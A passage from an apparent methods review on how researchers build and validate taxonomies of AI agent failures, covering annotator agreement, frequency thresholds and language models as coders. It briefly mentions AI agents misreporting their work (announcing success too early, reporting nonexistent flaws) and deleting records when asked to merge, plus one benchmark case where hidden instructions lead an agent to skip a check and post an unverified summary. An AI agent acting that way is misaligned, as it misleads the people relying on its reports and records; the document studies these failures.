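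Cemri and colleagues later ran another round on traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems they had not used to build MAST, and obtained a κ of 0.79 without changing the list. This is good evidence that the definitions work on unfamiliar systems. But they don't say that new people did the labelling, so we can't tell whether the agreement came from clear definitions or from the labellers' shared experience. The round also covered only about six traces, since the paper's human-labelled dataset has 21 and 15 of those belong to the first three rounds.

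With so few traces, small differences in κ mean little. Five traces and 14 modes give each annotator 70 yes-or-no decisions per round. Assuming each annotator flagged two modes per trace, two annotators would disagree on about 13 of the 70 decisions at a κ of 0.24, one or two at 0.92, and about three at 0.84. The improvement after the first round is therefore large, but the drop from 0.92 to 0.84 could come from one or two decisions.

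The rounds provide the least evidence about rare modes. A mode that occurs in one trace in 20 has a 60% chance of being absent from all ten traces in the last two rounds. If nobody flags a mode, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so κ for that mode is undefined (zero divided by zero). Cemri and colleagues report scores for whole rounds, and a round can score high without providing any evidence about several of the 14 modes.

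Fei and colleagues followed a similar procedure on a larger scale. Three experts labelled 50 runs of AI research agents using a taxonomy that eventually had 45 failure patterns. They revised the taxonomy between rounds and reached a κ of 0.85 in the fifth round. The paper describes only one sample, so the experts may have relabelled the same runs each time. If so, some of the improvement would come from remembering earlier discussions. MAST avoided this problem by using fresh traces.

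### Labelling by people who did not write the list

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing MAST's categories on newcomers. It builds four broad categories from six of MAST's modes. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised on examples, then separately labelled 536 failed runs, choosing every category that applied.

| Category | MAST modes it draws on | All three agree | Fleiss' κ |
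|---|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobeying the task specification | 91% | 0.70 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; not recognizing task completion | 69% | 0.37 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Failing to ask for clarification; task derailment | 79% | 0.72 |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 83% | 0.69 |

Luan and colleagues rewrote the categories and extended the third to cover tool failures and missing context, so this does not repeat MAST's own test. Still, every κ is below 0.79. Merging modes did not guarantee agreement either, since two of the four categories combine a pair of modes, and one has the highest κ and the other the lowest. The category with the lowest κ combines two of MAST's three most common modes.

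Repeated or stalled progress appears in 288 of the 536 runs in the final dataset, so rarity does not explain the 0.37. The difficulty is deciding when repetition becomes a failure, since an agent may have good reason to try a page again. Luan and colleagues count repetition as a failure only if the agent repeats itself after the trace has already shown that its plan cannot work. They do not count one justified retry or a retry with new information.

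The unclear boundary had a large effect on how often agents were counted as stuck. The final count was 288 runs, after a fourth annotator had reviewed every run with the power to overrule the other three. The agreement figures imply that the first three had each used this category for about 110 runs on average. In 86 of the 288 runs, none of them had used it.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,000 agent runs for testing whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour. Each unsafe run has one label for the source of the risk, one for the failure mode and one for the harm. Three graduate students researching agent safety labelled 50 unsafe runs using the full definitions, and the team compared the students' labels with the benchmark's final ones.

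| Type of label | Number of categories | Average match | Range across annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% | 82–86% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% | 60–72% |
| Harm | 10 | 84.7% | 80–88% |

These figures are raw matches with the benchmark, not κ between annotators, so they aren't directly comparable to MAST's 0.88. The larger number of failure modes explains little of the gap between the scores for failure modes and harms. If people used all the categories equally often, correcting for chance would give about 0.65 for failure modes and 0.83 for harms.

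The result for failure modes is more striking given how the team made the runs. A program chose a risk source, a failure mode and a harm, and language models then wrote a run to fit them. Five reviewers later checked all 1,000 runs and corrected 67 failure-mode labels. So the annotators were mostly looking at cases written to illustrate a particular failure, yet they chose a different one about a third of the time.

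One of the benchmark's examples suggests why. Hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat group. A coder could label this "improper tool use" because the agent trusted a tool's output without checking it, "procedural deviation or inaction" because it left out a required step, or "provide inaccurate, misleading, or unverified information" because of the post itself. All three labels fit, but the rules allow only one. The harm is easier to label because the coder only has to say what the post damaged.

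Other agent studies from 2026 also found moderate agreement on at least some categories. Early agreement on the 65-type taxonomy of Li and colleagues was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they attribute mainly to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer types. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two separate panels of three annotators labelled 182 failed runs using 18 categories. The pooled κ between the panels was 0.66, and 12 of the categories reached 0.5. Separate panels test agreement better than one group that talks between rounds. A panel could flag a category if just one member quoted evidence for it, so the others could not outvote someone who had noticed a rare failure.

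Sun, Wang and colleagues (*The Collaboration Tax*, 2026) asked four experts to judge 100 conversations between pairs of agents solving puzzles. Agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.69 on whether the agents had combined their information before answering, but 0.40 on whether every claim came from information one of them had been given. An expert can easily overlook one invented number in a long conversation. Agreement also depended on which experts were compared. The κ for whether an agent had asked its partner a specific question was 0.77 for one pair of experts and 0.47 for another, so a study with only two coders could have reported either figure.

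These studies used different tasks, statistics and numbers of categories, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other. Together, they make it unlikely that newcomers using MAST would reach an agreement score of 0.88, and suggest that modes such as step repetition would be among the hardest to label consistently.

### Applied alike, complete, or right

A high κ supports the claim that these coders can apply this list in much the same way. Claims that the list is complete or that its categories are the right ones need other evidence, though readers may take a high κ as support for them too.

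Coders can agree perfectly even when the list lacks a category, as with the fake nude images that both coders filed under "privacy loss". *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports κ separately for each of nine failure modes, which is good practice. The values range from 0.65 to 0.88, based on two experts and 330 cases. But the scores appear under the heading "Taxonomy Completeness Evaluation", and agreement on the nine modes cannot show whether another mode is missing.

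Letting coders say that nothing fits is a better check on completeness. Fei and colleagues had a language model match the problems it had found to their patterns, with "none" as a possible answer. They tracked how often it answered "none" and added a pattern whenever an unlabelled behaviour kept recurring. This can reveal gaps that κ would not, although a behaviour that appeared only once would still go unlabelled.

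Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct. In Luan and colleagues' study, the fourth annotator removed the label "task-constraint violation" from 16 runs that the other three had all given it. Either the three had made the same mistake or the fourth was wrong, and we cannot determine which from the agreement among the three. People with similar training who learn from the same examples may well make the same errors.

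The categories themselves may be wrong too. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* makes this point about its own labels, which came from language models, and describes two small checks. In one, two people answered factual questions about 12 failures, and the researchers worked out the category from the answers. In five of the 12, both people's answers led to the same category, which differed from the model's. In the other, people described six failures in their own words before they saw the taxonomy. These samples are too small to settle much, but this procedure lets people contradict the list, which they can't do if they only apply its labels.

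A category can have almost no examples. The 45 patterns of Fei and colleagues include "hallucinated reviewing", in which an agent reviewing its own work reports a flaw that isn't there. They say that genuine cases are nearly absent from their 800 runs, and they illustrate the pattern with a borderline one. Coders would easily agree that this failure is absent from almost every run, but their agreement would not show that the category belongs in a taxonomy based on observed failures.

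Whether a category is right depends partly on how people will use it, and a team can sometimes test this directly. Luan and colleagues used their four categories to choose a step in each failed run, gave the agent guidance about the problem there, and let it continue. This repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.7% when they intervened at a random step and 6.9% when they reran the whole task up to three times. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories and how much from finding the right step, and another set of categories might have done better. But the categories helped to repair failures even though annotators had agreed poorly about one of the four.

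## Majority and frequency thresholds, and what they remove

After merging their codes, teams often discard some of the remaining candidates. They may discard a candidate because few coders proposed it or because few cases show it. Researchers may call both kinds "rare", but a rule that removes one can easily keep the other.

### Coder votes, case counts and label votes

Suppose two engineers and a nurse separately read the same 150 traces from the clinic's agent and write their own codes. Three of their candidate categories look like this (the numbers are invented).

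| Candidate category | Coders who proposed it | Traces that at least one coder gave this label | Traces that at least two coders gave this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting when asked to merge | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Allergy note not carried over | 1 (the nurse) | 12 | 0 |
| Checking the wrong thing | 3 | 12 | 0 |

A *coder vote* keeps a category if enough coders proposed it. Under a two-of-three rule, the team would lose the nurse's category. A *case count* keeps a category if it appears in enough traces. With a minimum of three, the team would lose "deleting when asked to merge", even though every coder noticed it. A *label vote* decides whether a trace gets a label, for example when at least two coders chose it. This vote doesn't change the list of categories, but it would leave "checking the wrong thing" with no confirmed cases, because each coder found it in different traces. A team that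 used all three filters would publish no cases of these three failures.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "consensus" in a different sense. In that study, 272 experts rated a fixed list of 24 risks, and the consensus threshold applied to how closely their ratings clustered. Strong consensus on those ratings is not evidence about whether a 25th risk belongs on the list.

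### What published taxonomies require

For nine taxonomies from 2025 and 2026, the researchers describe how they reached their final categories but give no minimum number of coders who must propose a category or of cases that must show it. Three of the nine have no stated rule at all for keeping a category. Bai and colleagues merged, split or dropped categories after all the authors discussed them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, grouped the codes from 150 incidents into 23 failure modes without saying how many incidents a mode needed. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), which covers programming agents that failed to fix reported bugs, describes how annotators could propose changes to the list of categories but sets no minimum either.

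Four other teams mention frequency without giving a number. Li and colleagues required several records for a new type from GitHub but stated no such requirement for types from research papers. A failure that appeared only once could therefore become a type if it came from a paper but not if it came from GitHub. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who build websites by describing them to a language model, combined "less-frequent" harms.

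*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models break working code as a user keeps asking for changes. Three coders read 100 failures and removed candidate failure types that were "too rare, too ambiguous, or not distinguishable enough" to support stable rules. Readers cannot tell how many were removed for each reason. One type on the final list, in which later code omits something that earlier code did, accounts for only three of 384 failures (0.8%). A type that rare would appear at least twice in only about one in five random samples of 100 failures, so other equally rare types may have been left off the list.

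The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, used five language models as coders and discarded concepts whose frequency fell below a "removal threshold", but they do not give its value. In their pseudocode, a concept's frequency goes up by one each time any coder applies it to any record, so a concept that five coders applied to one record scores the same as a concept that one coder applied to five records. The score therefore combines how many coders applied a concept with how many records they applied it to. The pseudocode also stores which coders and records each concept came from, so the team could have counted coders and records separately.

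The last two teams require evidence instead of frequency. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that connects applications to several AI providers, includes a failure if its report is specific, links to a primary source and allows the team to establish the mechanism. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, a method that generates a separate taxonomy for each agent system. A model suggests some candidate categories in advance, and AdaMAST keeps those only if the system's traces support them. AdaMAST does have a numerical rule, but it is a vote on labels, in which two of four language models must recognise an error in a trace.

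### When one coder knows more than the others

Suppose a failure is present in the traces and each of three coders independently has a probability *p* = 0.367 of noticing it. A rule that requires at least two coders to notice the failure keeps the category with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 30%. If one coder is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, or about 75%.

Now suppose the nurse has a 0.9 chance of noticing the failure and each engineer has a 0.1 chance. The average is the same. The chance that the nurse and exactly one engineer notice it is 0.162, the chance that all three do is 0.009, and the chance that only the two engineers do is 0.001. The chance that at least two people notice it is therefore about 17%. The chance that at least one person does is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 92%. All of these probabilities are invented.

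| Chance of noticing the failure | All three must propose it | Two of three | Any coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.367 for each coder | 5% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.9 for the nurse, 0.1 for each engineer | 1% | 17% | 92% |

A majority rule therefore tends to remove categories that only one member has the knowledge to notice. A team might recruit a nurse because she will notice things that engineers miss, but it loses most of that benefit if it requires an engineer to have noticed them too. Adding engineers makes this worse. With four engineers and a three-of-five rule, the chance of keeping the nurse's category falls from 17% to about 5%, while the any-coder rule still keeps it 93% of the time. Categories that affected groups know from experience, such as the patient's "having to prove my own history", would face the same problem.

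Independence is a generous assumption here, because two engineers who trained together will probably notice many of the same failures. If they always noticed exactly the same ones, the two-of-three rule would keep everything they proposed and drop everything that only the nurse proposed. Her vote would never change the result, but the team could still report that three people coded the data.

Voting on labels can have a similar effect on counts. In the main annotation by Ma and colleagues, four authors each labelled all 384 failures from a fixed list. All four agreed on 277. For another 65, the majority label replaced a dissenting one. The remaining 42 had no majority, so a senior researcher decided them. These decisions could not remove a type from the list, but for a type with only three cases, one changed label alters the count by a third.

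AdaMAST's label vote comes before the models name the errors, so it may also affect which categories exist. Suppose one of the four models detects a certain error 90% of the time and each of the others detects it 10% of the time (these rates are also invented). The chance that the error gets two votes at least once is about 25% if it occurs in one trace and about 76% if it occurs in five, so common errors are more likely to pass. AdaMAST can add codes for failures that its list does not cover, but an error that never gets a second vote probably cannot prompt a new code.

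### When a failure must appear three times

The earlier calculation of what a team misses by stopping after 150 traces covered only whether a failure appears at all. A minimum case count requires it to appear repeatedly. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces, a random sample of 150 has a 22.1% chance of containing no cases, a 33.6% chance of exactly one, and a 25.3% chance of exactly two, which leaves a 19% chance of three or more.

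| Share of traces with the failure | At least one in 150 | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.95% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 2% | 95% | 80% | 58% |
| 1% | 78% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 1% | 0.05% |

With a three-trace minimum, a team that read 150 traces would have a 59% chance of seeing the 1% failure but discarding it. The team would need about 630 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples, compared with 299 for at least one. If coders recognise the failure only half the time, its effective rate is 0.5%, and the chance of keeping it after 150 traces falls to 4%.

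Whether a failure near the threshold is kept depends heavily on luck. A failure with a true share of 2% should appear three times on average, but it reaches three in only 58% of samples. Two teams that drew separate samples and applied the same rule would reach the same decision about it 51% of the time, barely more often than if they had decided by coin toss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of a related problem in taxonomies that rely on one run per task. Agents behave differently from run to run, so two categories with similar counts may swap ranks when the team repeats the tasks.

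The effect of a case minimum also depends on what counts as a case. For *AgentRx* (2026), a study of failures in agents' traces, three annotators first recorded every failure they saw, including those from which the agent recovered. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. A kind of error that agents usually correct could have dozens of cases among all recorded failures and almost none among the critical ones, so a team with a case minimum would have to decide which set to count.

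### Rare and severe failures

A minimum case count ignores severity, so it can exclude a rare failure that does the most damage. Suppose one failure affects 20% of an agent's tasks and wastes ten minutes each time, while another affects 0.1% and wastes 500 hours (invented figures). Over 1,000 tasks, the common failure wastes about 33 hours and the rare one 500. In a sample of 150 traces, the common failure is almost certain to appear at least three times, while the rare one has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so. Developers also have strong reasons to fix failures that are both common and severe, so the severe failures that remain in a mature system will probably be rare.

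In the study by Bai and colleagues, two codes had only one case each, so a minimum of two cases would remove both, regardless of their exploitability scores. The reintroduced security weakness had the highest score of any code. "Ambiguous Repair Intent" had the lowest, at 0.0, and the team kept it only to mark a boundary case.

A minimum of five cases would remove two more codes, "Missing Sanitization" and "Unsafe Default Retained", which have four cases each. In total, the team would lose four of its ten codes but only ten of its 170 cases (6%). The percentages would barely change, but someone writing one test per code would write six tests instead of ten. MAST, by contrast, keeps a mode with a share below 1%.

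### Where removed categories go

A team can delete a category, merge it into a broader one, or move its cases to "other". The OPPO team's pseudocode first treats similar concepts as candidates for merging, then deletes any concepts still below the threshold. A rare concept may therefore be kept as part of a similar one, but a rare concept that resembles no other is deleted, although it is probably more informative. The five coders listed 1,568 concepts, many of them presumably duplicates, which the team reduced to 51 and then to 14 categories. These totals don't separate merging from deletion, so readers can't tell how many distinct ideas the team dropped.

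Shin and colleagues began with 26 categories from four existing taxonomies of harm. Three authors looked for each harm in the website-building process and noted how many of their 63 sources reflected it. Over three rounds they removed harms that did not fit and combined less frequent ones, which left seven categories. One of the four taxonomies, by Weidinger and colleagues, has categories for environmental harm and malicious use, but neither is a heading in the final seven. In describing their method, Shin and colleagues do not explain whether they never selected these categories, judged them irrelevant or combined them with others.

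The combined harms can still appear as subtypes. One of the seven headings, "technical and professional harms", covers outdated coding practices, possible copyright violations and bills of thousands of dollars from a service with no spending limit. A reader of the full paper will find all three, but someone who counts cases under the seven headings will not know which of them occurred. "Less frequent" here means only that fewer sources mention a harm. Fifty of the 63 sources were blog posts, forum threads and similar material about vibe coding, and their writers are unlikely to include, for example, a blind visitor who cannot use the finished website.

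Categories can also disappear when a team presents its results. Paul and Nandy's main table names the three most common failure modes in each of five groups and puts the rest in rows such as "Other tool modes". These rows contain eight of the 23 modes and about 24 of the 150 incidents. Paul and Nandy released the complete taxonomy separately, but a reader who relies on the table will not learn what these modes are.

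The sociologist Susan Leigh Star studied such leftovers for years, partly with Geoffrey Bowker. In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) describes the official list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified". An occupation was to go there if its numbers were too small. Star points out that this rule would make "Prime Minister" a residual category, and that a similar rule for diseases would put a few cases of bubonic plague in a residual category too.

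Star's account of the early AIDS epidemic shows what can be lost by discarding rare cases. Health officials at first associated the disease with gay men, and an early name was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who did not fit, such as blood transfusion recipients, remained unexplained for several years. These few cases were evidence that the name was wrong. Star distinguishes between collecting statistics about what is common and watching for a single important event. A frequency threshold suits only the first purpose, but a taxonomy of AI failures often has to serve both.

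### The case for thresholds

Coders propose many spurious categories because they misread traces, invent distinctions that nobody else can see, and rename old problems. Suppose there are 40 possible spurious categories, and each of three coders has a 10% chance of proposing each one (invented figures). Accepting every category that any coder proposes would let about 11 of them onto the list, while requiring two of the three coders to propose a category would let in about one. Every spurious category takes up coders' time and may later become a test that measures nothing useful.

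A rare category can also be real but unusable. With only one example, a team may not know which features define the failure and which belong to that particular trace. Ma and colleagues wanted every label to have a concrete decision rule, which is difficult to write from a single case.

Duplicates are another reason to prune, but a threshold is a poor way to find them. TRAIL, a collection of agent traces with expert labels, has one category for deviating from the task and another for doing something other than the task. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes a model that skipped a planned search and answered from memory, a single action that received both labels. If both categories are common, a case count will keep them both. If coders have split one real failure into three duplicates with two cases each, a minimum of three will delete all six cases. Teams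 should merge duplicates before applying any threshold.

Thresholds also protect a list from one coder's fixation. An engineer who believes that agents are always trying to deceive people might label half the traces "deception" when the agents have only made mistakes. This is a serious problem for an any-coder rule because the votes look the same as they do for the nurse, with one person seeing the category almost everywhere and the others hardly seeing it. Counting votes cannot show whether the lone coder is an expert or is wrong, so the others have to look at the traces to find out.

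### Keeping minority categories

One solution is to let any coder propose a category and then ask the others to judge it after seeing the relevant traces. An engineer who would never have noticed the missing allergy note may recognise the problem when the nurse points to it. Suppose each of the other two coders accepts a genuine category 90% of the time and a fixation 20% of the time (invented figures). If at least one of them must agree, the team keeps 99% of the genuine categories that a lone coder proposes and 36% of the fixations. If both must agree, it keeps 81% and 4%. Under either rule, the nurse's category is much more likely to survive than under a vote on what each coder noticed alone.

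The bug-fixing study used a procedure of this kind. Any annotator could flag a case that the codebook did not cover and propose a change, and the annotation tool notified the others. Four annotators reviewed the proposals, and a senior author settled disputes. This procedure takes time. The main stage covered 150 failed cases and took about 620 person-hours, although that figure includes all the ordinary labelling. The procedure can also reintroduce the pressure to conform that Halpin described, since a junior coder may withdraw a good proposal when senior colleagues doubt it. Asking the others for written judgements before any discussion would reduce that pressure.

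A team can also keep a doubtful category and mark it as doubtful, as Fei and colleagues did with reasoning failures. The clinic's published record of its decisions might look like this invented example.

| Candidate | Coders | Traces | Possible consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting when asked to merge | 3 of 3 | 1 | Permanent loss of records | Keep, with a note that it rests on one trace |
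| Allergy note not carried over | 1 of 3 | 12 | Dangerous prescription | Keep, because both engineers agreed after rereading |
| Announcing success too early | 2 of 3 | 2 | Staff rely on an old record | Merge into "reporting success without looking" |
| Overly cheerful tone | 1 of 3 | 9 | None found | Remove |

Such a table would let a safety team write a test for the deletion problem without mistaking it for a common one. It would also show a later team that "announcing success too early" was once a separate category, in case new traces give a reason to separate it again. For a similar reason, *Whose Risks Count?* keeps two records apart when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, since wrongly merging them would erase an incident, while failing to merge them would only leave a duplicate. Merging categories causes the same problem if the team publishes only the merged list,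 because readers who could have combined two categories themselves have no way to separate them.

Exempting severe failures from the minimum case count deals more directly with rare disasters. But somebody has to judge severity, often from a single case, and a coder who wants to keep a favourite category has a reason to call it severe. Teams can limit this by writing the criteria before they read the traces, for example "could cause death" or "destroys data that nobody can restore". They can also record severity separately from frequency. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* marks a plausible worst case when reports do not confirm that the harm fully occurred, and treats these marks as indicative only. *FailureAtlas* avoids the problem by judging the evidence, so one well-documented report can be enough. But its requirement to establish the mechanism suits ordinary software faults, where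 someone can trace the code, much better than model behaviour that nobody can yet explain.

Publishing each coder's original labels, as Im did, takes little work and lets readers apply their own thresholds. A hospital could keep everything the nurse noticed, while a researcher comparing two agents might use only labels on which two coders agreed. The labels need definitions and links to the traces to be useful, but a real clinic could not publish its patients' records. Most users of a taxonomy will also never open the label file, so a severe failure that one coder saw once should still be in the taxonomy itself.

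## Language models as coders

Reading cases by hand is slow, and a company that runs agents may collect thousands of traces a day. Many teams therefore give some of the reading to language models, either to invent categories or to decide which categories from a finished list apply to each case. If a model applies the categories wrongly, the counts will be wrong, but people can find these mistakes by relabelling a sample. A model that invents the categories may leave a failure off the list, and relabelling cases with that list won't reveal the omission.

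### How AutoTraceGT builds a list

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a program that follows the steps of grounded theory with language models as the analysts, working in four roles.

The first does open coding, one trace at a time. It reads up to 50 messages at once and carries a short memo from one part of the trace to the next. For each episode it writes a code of two to five words, the step numbers, a quotation and a memo. Under its instructions, a code must name the kind of behaviour, not the action. If a system requests the same directory three times, for example, the code should be "re-examines same ground without advancing", not "requests directory listing repeatedly". The model must also avoid terms such as "hallucination" and rewrite any code it could have written before reading the trace.

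The second role groups the codes from a batch of 30 traces into categories and looks for relations between them. It can keep a category with only one example but must mark it as "thin". It lists codes that fit no category as "underdeveloped" and notes what data might develop them.

The third role, the manager, compares each batch's categories with the running codebook. It can add, merge, split or flag a category, and logs a reason each time. Its instructions favour merging whenever a compatible category already exists. The program stops reading when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's decisions in two consecutive batches. The fourth role then chooses a core category and writes an explanation of why the agents fail.

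A researcher can use the log to question a merge afterwards. In one run on traces from a programming agent, the manager created the category "edit application errors" with nine examples. By the tenth version of the codebook, it had merged ten more proposals into the category, which had grown to 84 examples. These include edits to the wrong file, edits that break the code's syntax, and duplicated code. Li and colleagues, who split failures that need different remedies, would probably separate these, because a syntax check catches syntax errors but not a well-formed edit to the wrong file.

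Lu and colleagues tested the preference for merging by rerunning the later stages with instructions that favoured neither merging nor adding. The resulting codebook had 26 categories instead of 20. They also switched off early stopping for this run, so some of the extra six may come from the longer run. The average share of additions hardly changed (12.5% before, 12.9% after), which suggests that the preference for merging did not make the program stop.

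The stopping rule is loose, since the program can stop while almost one decision in five still creates a new category. Lu and colleagues chose this 20% threshold because it was the smallest at which every dataset finished within a reasonable computing budget. Most runs ended well below it, with a median of 5.6% on the programming traces. But the program also stops early for a tool meant to analyse thousands of traces. Three runs with reported costs ended after three, four and six batches, or about 90 to 180 traces. A random sample of 90 traces has about a 40% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of traces. These codebooks cost between $0.74 and $1.91 each, so a team could afford to run the program on several hundred more traces before stopping.

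### Comparison with lists made by people

Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's categories with those that human experts had made from failed traces on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (online shopping tasks). In the table below, recall is the share of human categories with a counterpart in the model's list, and precision is the share of the model's categories with a counterpart in the human list. The last column shows how often the model's list covered the experts' written explanations of individual failures.

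| Benchmark | Recall | Precision | Explanations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

The recall and precision figures are best read as approximate, because they do not match the paper's counts. For example, the human list for ALFWorld has 15 categories, and no whole number of categories is 75.0% of 15. The paper also reports that 17 of the model's 50 categories had no human counterpart, which would put precision at 65%, 53% and 85%. Both sets of figures show a large but incomplete overlap between the model's categories and the human ones.

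The GAIA row shows most clearly what the model missed. The model's list lacked about a quarter of the human categories and covered only 58% of the experts' explanations. A team using this list alone would have no suitable category for about two in five of the failures the experts had explained.

A category with no human counterpart could be the model's invention or something people had overlooked. Two graduate students reviewed all 17 such categories and judged every one to be a real behaviour. Both considered 14 to be failures, and the other three were behaviours that tend to accompany failure. The students read the model's memos alongside the trace excerpts, which may have made the categories easier to accept, but since they rejected none, the model probably did not make them up.

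Lu and colleagues give one example from each benchmark of a behaviour that the human list missed:

- In ALFWorld, "noncompliant inaction" means that the agent has to choose an action and chooses none. The human list had "invalid action" and "impossible action", but both assume that the agent tried something.
- In GAIA, "signaled-but-unrealized shifts" means that the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. The human list sorted failures by the part of the agent responsible, such as planning or action, and this one falls between two parts.
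- In WebShop, "mode oscillation without synthesis" means that the agent switches rapidly between turning pages and starting again without using what it has seen. The human list had only the broad label "inefficient plan".

A person could easily have noticed any of these. The experts seem to have missed them because of how they organised the categories, and the third case is only a difference in level of detail.

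GPT-5 decided which categories matched. To check it, two graduate students judged 100 pairs of categories without seeing its answers. The students agreed with each other at κ = 0.74 and with the model at κ = 0.66 and 0.76, so the model agreed with each student about as well as they agreed with each other. Where both students disagreed with the model, they judged that it had missed seven matches and wrongly accepted one. True recall may therefore be higher than the table shows, and some of the apparently new categories may have counterparts in the human list.

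Reading traces in batches seems to help. When the same model read as many traces as it could take in at once and wrote a list in one go, it reached recalls of only 60.0%, 54.5% and 63.6%. This comparison does not separate the effect of repeatedly comparing batches from the effect of reading more traces.

### Three other procedures

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, mostly study wrong answers to benchmark questions. ErrorMap is their procedure, and ErrorAtlas is the list of 17 broad categories it produced from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. A model first compares each wrong answer with a reference answer, if there is one, and with up to three correct answers from other models. It identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. A model then groups these labels into categories, revising the list after each batch of 500. It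 receives the labels and their frequencies but not the answers behind them, so it cannot detect when one label covers two different mistakes.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* presents DEFT, a list of 14 types of failure in agents that search the web and write long reports. Five language models from different companies served as coders. People did more in the later stages, when three experts labelled samples over three rounds and spent about five hours after each round discussing disagreements and refining definitions.

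Cemri and colleagues use AdaMAST to generate a separate list of failures for each agent system, covering the system as a whole, particular roles within it, and subject knowledge. On average, the lists for two different domains shared only 14% of their combined codes. The overlap rose to 50% when they matched the codes to a fixed set of general failures, such as looping and breaking format rules. The systems therefore shared many broad problems but few specific ones. The 14% would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between two lists made for the same system, because a model may also produce different names for the same failures on a second run.

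| Procedure | Rule for merging | Cases that fit nowhere | Minimum support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTraceGT | Merge a new category into a compatible existing one | Listed as underdeveloped codes | One example is enough, but the category is marked as thin |
| ErrorAtlas | A model groups labels into at most 25 categories | The model may ignore unclear data when making the list, and use "Other" when applying it | Rare categories left out, with no number given |
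| DEFT | If two concepts have a similarity of at least 0.6, a model decides whether to merge them | Infrequent concepts deleted | A frequency cut-off with no value given |
| AdaMAST | Models remove duplicates within each group of codes, then across groups | Later rounds can add codes for uncovered failures | Evidence in the traces, with no minimum number of cases |

AutoTraceGT preserves rare failures best, because it keeps a category with only one example and reports how little evidence supports it. ErrorAtlas has the strictest size limit, 25 categories, so a dataset with 26 distinct errors would force a merge whatever those errors were. AdaMAST has no fixed size. In 203 recorded runs, deduplication and other checks reduced the median list length from 24 codes to 20, but 15 of the lists grew.

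AdaMAST also automates the process of revising codes until coders agree. Four models apply the draft list of codes to batches of five traces that were not used to build it. The program accepts the list once the models' average κ for broad areas of failure reaches 0.75 and the list covers enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds. It may therefore merge the codes for two failures that the models confuse without anyone considering whether the difference matters. Cemri and colleagues say that passing this test shows only that models can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct.

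### What models overproduce

Models differ widely in how many codes they write. When the five DEFT coders coded the same group of records, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 477 concepts and Grok 4 produced 29. In another group, the numbers were 197 and 17. After the first round of merging and deleting, each coder had 8 to 21 concepts left per group. Most of the extra concepts must have been near-duplicates or rare, but some of DeepSeek's discarded concepts may have described real failures that no other coder recorded.

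Models can also report failures that did not happen. Before labelling a record, the DEFT coders read both the record and a model's report on what had gone wrong in it. In a report that the OPPO team prints as a representative example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described "Obsidian Bases", a feature of the note-taking program Obsidian, as an agent's invention, and events dated July 2025 as "entirely false future events". Obsidian did release a core feature called Bases in 2025. The model seems to have treated something newer than its training data as a fabrication. Fabrication is DEFT's most common category, with 19% of failures, but one example doesn't show how many of those cases have the same problem. All five coders could have repeated the mistake because they read the same report.

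A reference answer can also create false errors by including more than the question asks for. In one of ErrorMap's examples, a user asks what Tasmar, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, contains. The answer correctly names the active ingredient, tolcapone, but the reference also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc. ErrorMap labels the answer "Omission of Required Ingredient List". The question does not clearly ask for that list, though some users would want it. "Missing required element" is the most common category in ErrorAtlas, at 15.6%, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe it as prevalent but little discussed. Part of that share may come from treating everything in a reference answer as required.

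The instructions can also introduce categories. The DEFT coders started with three "seed" concepts drawn from earlier research, including the MAST paper. One of them, "failure to understand requirements", appears in the final list with almost exactly the same definition. The other two, about skipping searches and breaking format rules, closely resemble two other final categories. These three final categories account for 38% of all failures counted. These problems may simply be common, but a coder given them as examples is also more likely to look for them.

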